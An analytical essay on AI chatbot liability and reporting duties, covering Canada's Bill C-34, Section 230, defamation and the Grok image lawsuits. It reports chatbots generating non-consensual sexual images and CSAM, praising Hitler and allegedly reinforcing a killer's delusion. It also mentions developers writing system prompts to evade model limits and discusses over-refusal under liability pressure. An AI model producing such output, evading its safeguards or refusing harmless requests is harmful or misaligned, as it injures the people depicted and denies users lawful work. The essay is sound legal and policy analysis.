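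The bill does not require companies to call the police. If a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his wife, the company must give him the number of a crisis service but does not have to alert anyone. Ministers could add measures for such emergencies by regulation, and according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement. The same article puts the maximum penalty for a company at C$20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

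British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked Ottawa to go further and amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that he doesn't think the Code needs changing, because its existing offences and the bill together would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. He may be right about chatbots that encourage violence, but his argument doesn't cover a company that notices a dangerous user and doesn't report it, since the bill wouldn't make that unlawful.

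The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that members would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so its view of the police question will probably prevail. The blog's account of the hearings mostly covers an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech.

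### Prevention against false reports

The February 2026 shooting, which killed eight people, illustrates the case for a duty to report. In June 2025, OpenAI had a name, a reason for concern and employees who wanted to act, but it did not alert the police, who had the power to visit the house. Nobody can know whether a visit would have prevented the shooting, but a report would have given the police a chance to try.

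Almost all users who sound dangerous are not. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million, or 100 people, is planning a serious attack. If the company referred 80 of them to the police and wrongly referred one in 10,000 of its other users, it would hand over about 10,080 names, and about 0.8% of the referrals would be correct. For at least half to be correct, the company could wrongly refer no more than 80 people, or one in every 1.25 million users.

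A mistaken report can send armed police to an innocent person's home. In August Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. He had allegedly claimed to own a rifle, so the report was reasonable even if he was joking. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold for reporting could catch a novelist working on a murder plot.

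Someone with violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because he is afraid to tell a person, and a good answer might steer him towards help. If he expects to be reported to the police, he will probably say nothing, or switch to a model on his own computer, where nobody would report him.

Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, thinks that forcing companies to set up a surveillance system probably goes too far, though she concedes that chatbots give people information that could help them commit mass killings. Her objection is strongest against a duty to screen chats. It is weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where most of the intrusion had happened before anyone thought of the police, because the company already screened its users' chats and its staff had read the worrying ones.

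A duty limited to what human reviewers have seen would reflect that difference, but it would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers. Legislators could weaken that incentive by requiring a basic level of review for the most serious flags, but this would bring back some of the surveillance Younes fears.

Bill C-34 may pressure companies to report conversations even without a duty to do so. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that unclear obligations and heavy penalties will lead companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This is plausible, since a chatbot can't interrupt a conversation about killing someone unless some system has examined it. But the bill gives companies a defence if they took proper care, so a firm with sensible criteria would have less reason to report every dark remark.

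### Publishing the figures

Under the bill, each company would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish most of it. The plan would have to describe the criteria, "if any", that the company uses to decide when to notify the police of a risk to someone's life. It would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, but the published version would have to omit the circumstances.

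The words "if any" allow a company to have no criteria, provided it says so. Even so, publishing the criteria with the total is better than publishing the total alone. If a company's referrals rise from 100 to 1,000 in a year, its users may have become more dangerous or the company may have lowered its threshold, and a reader who can see the criteria has some chance of telling which. Under California's SB 243, by contrast, companies will report yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027, but the counts won't show how many were needed.

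The items listed in the Canadian plan don't include how many referrals led the police to find a real threat. That number would help most in settling the argument over prevention versus privacy. Companies often won't know it, so the police would have to supply it.

### Three events under every rule

The table shows what a company would have to report if each of three events happened in January 2027. It also includes two rules that wouldn't apply by then.

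| Rule | Posts like Grok's in July 2025 | A user's suicide | A flagged threat of violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| Code of Practice, under Article 55 | Doubtful; if so, AI Office within 15 days | AI Office within 10 days, if the model is reasonably likely to have contributed | Not unless serious harm follows |
| DSA, Article 18 | No | Not normally | Police or courts, promptly, if the service is a host |
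| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | No | No |
| US duty on CSAM | No | No | No |
| China's Interim Measures | The authorities, with no fixed number of days | Only if a reply was illegal | The authorities, if the user was breaking the law |
| California's SB 243, from July 2027 | No | Crisis referrals only, in a yearly count | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34, if passed | No individual report | No individual report | Number of police referrals, in the safety plan |

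Grok praised Hitler in front of millions of people, but it is unclear whether xAI would have to report the posts under the European code. To be reportable, they would have to involve a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The EU's 2008 hate speech law is addressed to member states, so xAI could argue that it places no obligation on a company. The AI Office might answer that the posts breached other rules, such as those on discrimination.

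A suicide fits the code better, but the provider first has to learn of it. A chatbot company sees only that a user has stopped writing, so the ten-day reporting period may not begin until a lawyer's letter arrives. The company then has to judge whether its model is reasonably likely to have contributed to the death. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company taking that position will be reluctant to report a likely link to the Commission, even if the Commission promises not to treat the report as an admission.

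Even a completed attack can fall outside the reporting duties in the American frontier laws. About 33 people were killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge, below California's threshold of more than 50, and a shotgun isn't one of the weapons the law covers. Outside China, Article 18 of the DSA is the only duty in the table that would send a name to the police within days over a threat nobody has yet carried out. Reports under Article 18 go to the authorities of the member state concerned, so OpenAI might have to report a threat typed in Lyon to the French police but could still lawfully withhold one typed in Tumbler Ridge.

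## Liability when a user prompts output that harms someone else

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were using the chatbots that their parents blame for their deaths. But when a user has Grok undress a woman in a photo, the woman did not write the prompt and may never have used Grok. Both the user who requested the image and the provider whose system generated it contributed to her injury, and each can blame the other.

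X and its sister company xAI, now officially called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blame the user. When Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images in November 2026, xAI replied that people who try to make such material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

Claimants and state attorneys general blame the chatbot's design. In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI that Grok's ability to make non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. They acknowledged the role of "bad actors" but complained that Grok had made the abuse as easy as clicking a button, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

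The EU's ban on nudification takes a middle position. It holds the provider responsible for output that was foreseeable and took little technical effort to produce, unless the provider had adequate safeguards.

These positions are partly compatible, because two parties can be liable for the same injury. A court could agree with X that the user committed a crime and still order xAI to pay damages.

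### Section 230

American providers can try to avoid that result with Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Under its main rule, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. A company can therefore be immune for some of the material on its site but not the rest. Section 230 is not a defence to federal criminal charges, such as those for CSAM.

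Courts decide who developed a piece of content by asking who materially contributed to what makes it unlawful. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, explains this test with a case about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The site required users to answer discriminatory questions, so it lost its Section 230 protection for the resulting profiles, but it kept that protection for an open "Additional Comments" box because it hadn't told anyone what to write there.

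Grok also accepts open-ended prompts, so a provider's best argument is that the user supplies both the photo and the unlawful idea, and the chatbot only carries out the instruction. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that Section 230 can protect generative AI platforms. Others who take this view compare chatbots to search engines, which courts have protected even though software selects the snippets they display.

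Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Their opinion doesn't bind the courts, but the law's wording supports it. A user who types "remove her clothes" doesn't draw the body in the picture, so Grok seems responsible for creating it at least "in part".

Liability may depend on how much of the harmful content the user supplied. If a user tells a chatbot to repeat a libel word for word, as people could with Microsoft's Tay, the content is arguably all the user's. If a user asks a neutral question and the chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the company can hardly claim that the accusation came from another content provider. A request to undress someone in a photo falls between these cases.

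The main rulings on generative AI come from trial judges in northern California, and none is about a chatbot's answers. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the judge held that X didn't lose its legal protection by using generative AI to moderate content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the judge refused to dismiss a case in which Meta's tools allegedly improved the look of scam advertisements.

*Bouck v. Meta* is the closest case to Grok's. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes how investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing advertisements that Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired the text but held that it was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, because the plaintiffs complained only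 that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

*Bouck* offers claimants only limited support. As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, Seeborg had made no findings of fact, and in June he dismissed the case. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the lies, the investors were really complaining of securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from suing over that under state law. Claimants against xAI face a similar problem, because presenting Grok as an author makes its output look more like speech that the First Amendment protects.

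An appeals court may not settle the question soon. In August, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that early dismissal was Section 230's main benefit. A provider that is denied protection at the start now has to pay for a lawsuit before it can appeal, and many will settle first, as Character Technologies did in the Garcia case.

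### Defamation

Defamation law already had rules for false statements about third parties. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had quickly learned that it was. She also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had been harmed.

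In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI after Grok falsely posted on X that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The outcome differed from that of the ChatGPT case partly because Campact only wanted the statement stopped, which didn't require proof of carelessness or loss. Grok's post was also public, whereas ChatGPT's statement was made only to one journalist, who was sceptical of it.

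OpenAI's victory over Walters may not help providers much when the reader believed the chatbot. Someone who loses a job because an employer trusted a criminal record the chatbot invented would have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked, although a disclaimer might still protect the provider.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over statements its AI generated about him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she postponed ruling on the novel legal questions. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased its model against him and says he learned this from the chatbot. This is poor evidence, since a chatbot that generates false claims about him may also do so about Google.

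### Lawsuits over Grok's images

People shown in Grok's images began suing in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) stresses that Grok both altered the pictures and posted them, after a user merely tagged it. X therefore can't easily compare itself to a site that hosts pictures made elsewhere.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people. Three use X and say Grok altered their photos in early January. The fourth isn't alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and those pictures never appeared on X. Her claim is based entirely on the images being made, so it tests the provider's liability more directly than the others.

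Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says Grok produced pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab, and when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. If she can prove this, X will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the pictures. Neither the EU ban nor the Take It Down Act would cover the removal of her hijab by itself, because it isn't nudity, although for her it was part of the abuse.

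Other suits involve children. Three Tennessee teenagers say that Grok turned their photos into CSAM, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects their case to test Section 230. A claimant from Wyoming says her stepfather made more than 7,000 abusive images from one photo of her at age 11. She also alleges that xAI sent the national clearing house only the original photo and didn't respond when police asked for the generated ones. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI reused abusive output as training material. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

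So far, xAI has fought hardest over where the cases are heard. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas, and in July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of one suit there, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, for bringing her case in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). But in September the judge in San José refused to pause the class action or send it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. People who have never used X or Grok have the simplest argument against such a clause, which is that they never agreed to it.

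### The Virginia and Oregon suits

Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, X and SpaceX on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia says that xAI removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users. It quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. It also says that X misled the public in January by announcing restrictions while the standalone app kept generating images that undressed people. Virginia adds that limiting Grok's image generation to paying users merely made the abuse profitable.

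The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies behind X and Grok of promoting both as safe. Oregon and Virginia want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged violations.

States can avoid the hardest legal questions by suing a company over misleading promises about its safeguards. Section 230 doesn't apply to those promises because they are the company's own words, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The states also don't have to prove who created each image.

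Consumer law mainly protects customers. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says that false reassurances misled the millions of Virginians with X accounts and that it is seeking justice for them. A woman without an account may have suffered more than any of them, but nobody misled her into trusting X.

The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The companies would owe $2.5 billion if a court counted each of a million misled users, but they might owe less than a small claimant's legal fees if it counted each misleading announcement.

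### Action against users

xAI has put its own theory into practice by suing users. In July it sued a man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By late November it had brought at least three such suits (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)).

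xAI is suing a user it accuses of manipulating Grok in breach of its terms. Under an indemnity clause, it also wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains. Masnick, who wrote the article, has long argued that users should answer for what they do with online tools, but he finds it odd for xAI to sue over a use that Musk had encouraged. Musk had asked Grok to put his own face on a bikini picture and called the result "perfect". That undermines any claim that bikini edits were an abuse of the product, but it does not excuse CSAM.

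An indemnity protects xAI only up to the amount the user can pay. If victims won $5 million from xAI and the user had $50,000, xAI would still bear 99% of the cost. The clause also may not bind every user. In August a federal judge held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given one user clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. She was deciding where to hear a privacy case, but the same reasoning could defeat an indemnity claim.

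Criminal cases against users are moving faster. In its July complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for CSAM, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is one known arrest for every 214 suspended accounts. The rate should rise as investigations finish, and some users live abroad or have several accounts, but it is still low enough that an offender might expect to avoid arrest.

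### Alien Chat

In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Users had typed the prompts in private chats, but the court found that the developers had written system prompts to get around the underlying model's limits on sexual content.

The developers appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai heard the case in January 2026 but adjourned without ruling. The developers said they had only wanted their characters to be more lifelike.

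The sentences look harsh because the conversations were private and had no victim comparable to the women in Grok's pictures. In the United States, the First Amendment would protect much sexual text written for adults. But the court's use of the system prompt makes sense, because a provider's instructions are good evidence of what it wanted the chatbot to do. Virginia is using Grok's published instructions in the same way.

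### When a user attacks someone

The link between output and injury is less direct when a user commits violence. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him.

Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also gone to court. In one case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert expects that case to serve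 as a model for other claimants (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

OpenAI can cite *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, in its defense. The family of a man killed by Islamic State had sued Twitter for aiding terrorism, because the group used Twitter and the site's algorithms recommended the group's posts. The court unanimously rejected the claim because Twitter had treated the terrorists like any other users and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Claimants can answer that a chatbot writes advice for one person about that person's plan. They can also sue for negligence, which doesn't require the company to have wanted to help.

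A criminal case would be even harder, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone at the company knew of the plan or intended to assist it. Usually nobody there has read the conversation. The Tumbler Ridge case is unusual because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the user's account months before she attacked. That makes it easier to argue that the company should have foreseen violence, though this is far from showing that anyone there intended to help.

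### Four cases under three legal systems

Four cases involving the same injury, a realistic fake nude of an adult who did not consent, illustrate the differences. In the first, a user asks plainly for the image and gets it. In the second, the user spends hours defeating safeguards that stop almost everyone else. In the third, someone retrains an open-weight model to make nudes. In the fourth, the chatbot posts the image on a social network.

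| Case | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | User, if they publish it; provider's liability unsettled | Provider, unless its safeguards were adequate | Provider, as producer |
| Deliberate circumvention | Mainly the user | Mainly the user, if the safeguards were adequate | Provider must still remove the content and act against the user |
| Altered open-weight model | Mainly whoever altered or used it | Whoever publishes the altered version as a system | Whoever offers it to the public as a service |
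| Public posting | User and possibly provider; platform must remove it on request | Provider, if its safeguards were inadequate; the platform also has DSA duties | Provider, with further duties for the platform |

The three systems differ most clearly when a user makes a plain request for the picture. In the United States, no general federal law forbids a provider from making it, so the victim has to rely on state law, negligence or product liability, and overcome any Section 230 defence. In the EU, an authority can fine the provider for inadequate safeguards even if nobody shares the picture. China treats the provider as the producer, so it doesn't need a test of foreseeability.

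A fine doesn't compensate the person in the picture, but European victims can claim damages under data protection law, and the new product liability rules can cover psychological injury. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court held in a case over false information about a university that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that a provider owes damages only if it was at fault. The strict Chinese rule that treats providers as "producers" therefore mainly governs what the authorities can demand.

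When a user deliberately circumvents safeguards, some of the uncertainty about liability in the United States recedes. A provider whose safeguards stopped nearly everyone can plausibly argue that it took reasonable care and that the user caused the injury. A provider in the EU can argue something similar, although it must correct misuse that it sees or that people report. The text of China's Interim Measures contains no exemption for skilled circumvention, so the provider must still remove the output and fix the model, though officials can presumably be more lenient about penalties.

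All three legal systems tend not to hold the original developer of the open-weight model liable, but for different reasons. An American court would consider whether the alteration was foreseeable and how much it changed the product. In the EU, the test is whether the alteration was a significant technical modification. China's rules cover only public services, so they don't apply to a person who runs the altered model alone at home. In all three places, the victim may be able to sue only an anonymous person who has no money.

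Posting the picture publicly harms the person in it a second time, because other people see it. It also weakens the provider's position in America, because the company can no longer argue that it only supplied a private tool and the user chose to publish. But the federal crime requires someone to publish the image knowingly, which describes the user who tagged Grok better than the software that replied. X would have to remove the picture on request either way. In Europe, the Hamburg decision suggests that a court may treat a chatbot's post as the provider's own, and the platform must also address the systemic risk.

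### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That seems to be the user, who can avoid the harm at no cost by not typing the request. But liability deters people only if they expect the law to be enforced against them, and xAI's own figures suggest that most users won't be caught soon. Many are also too poor to compensate the people they harm.

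The provider can stop thousands of users with one safeguard. Anthropic's classifiers need little extra computing, though an image filter might need more. Reuters' tests showed that Grok's rivals already refused such requests. Only the provider can see that a user is trying again after 20 failed attempts.

Both parties can be held responsible. Making the provider liable for missing safeguards and the user liable for the request gives each a reason to take the precautions it can. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can take precautions before release but can't monitor how the model is used afterwards.

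### Does liability cause over-refusal?

A company can be liable for harmful images that users prompt its AI to make. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has prohibited companies from letting users create realistic images of intimate parts that the original photo didn't show, with a penalty of $500,000 for each "access, download, or use". xAI sued to block the law and said it would have to restrict Grok's image editing because it faced strict liability, with no safe harbour for companies that take proper precautions. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) notes that the law could even cover people who edit pictures of themselves.

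Suppose a provider earns one cent per image and pays $500,000 for each forbidden picture it produces. It then loses money on average by accepting any request with more than a one in 50 million chance of producing one. With a $2,500 penalty, the break-even chance is one in 250,000. Companies also care about their reputation and customers, but no image filter is accurate enough to comfortably meet the one in 50 million threshold.

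There is little evidence that xAI restricted lawful editing. Masnick found no announced changes two days after the law took effect, though the company might have made some quietly. Civil liberties concerns about the law go beyond xAI's profits. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but says the final one doesn't strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims.

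On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI's challenge continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. A lower court had refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue.

Liability can lead providers to refuse harmless requests, but the kind of liability matters more than liability itself. A company with good safeguards has much less reason to over-refuse if it is not liable for the rare harmful picture that gets through. The EU's ban works this way, despite its vague standard. Making the user solely responsible would avoid over-refusal entirely, but would give providers no legal reason to fix a system like Grok as it was in January.

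### Does the user's crime break the chain of causation?

American courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as the real cause of an injury. But they make an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on a tenant's door broken can't escape liability just because a burglar caused the harm.

A fake nude fits the exception well. Providers put safeguards on image generators because some users will ask for such pictures, so a provider can hardly call those requests an unexpected intervention. The image itself is also most or all of the injury, and the user needs no skill or effort beyond writing the prompt to produce it.

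Liability is harder to establish for a shooting. The gunman has to get a weapon, go to the place and pull the trigger, and he might have found the same information in a library. A claimant would have to show that the chatbot's answers made a difference. That could be easier if the chatbot strengthened the gunman's delusion over several months than if it answered one factual question. What the provider knew also matters, since a company that has flagged a user for violence can't claim that violence by that user was unimaginable.

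### Is a chatbot like any other tool?

People don't sue pencil makers over cruel drawings, and photo-editing software could produce fake nudes long before Grok. Like Grok, Sony's video recorders had substantial lawful uses, and for that reason the Supreme Court refused in 1984 to hold Sony liable for people who used them to copy films.

But Sony had no further part in what an owner copied after it sold the recorder. Grok makes each picture on the company's own computers, after receiving an instruction that says what the user wants, and supplies the skill needed to make it. It is more like a portrait studio that takes orders from strangers and could refuse to paint a customer's neighbour naked. The comparison with a pencil is even weaker if the company also publishes the picture, which is like the studio hanging the painting in the street.

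A company's marketing can affect its liability even for an ordinary tool. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable for its users' copying because it had promoted its software for that purpose. Grokster was a copyright case, so it doesn't decide the suits over Grok, but it helps explain why Virginia has emphasized "spicy mode". A court could accept that image generators have many good uses and still object to how one company marketed its own.

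The comparison with tools works best for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Its developer, like Sony, doesn't receive users' requests and can't refuse them. But if courts excuse such developers altogether, a company could reduce its liability by releasing the model and giving up control over its use. Judging developers on their safeguards at release would avoid rewarding that choice without making them responsible for everything users later do.
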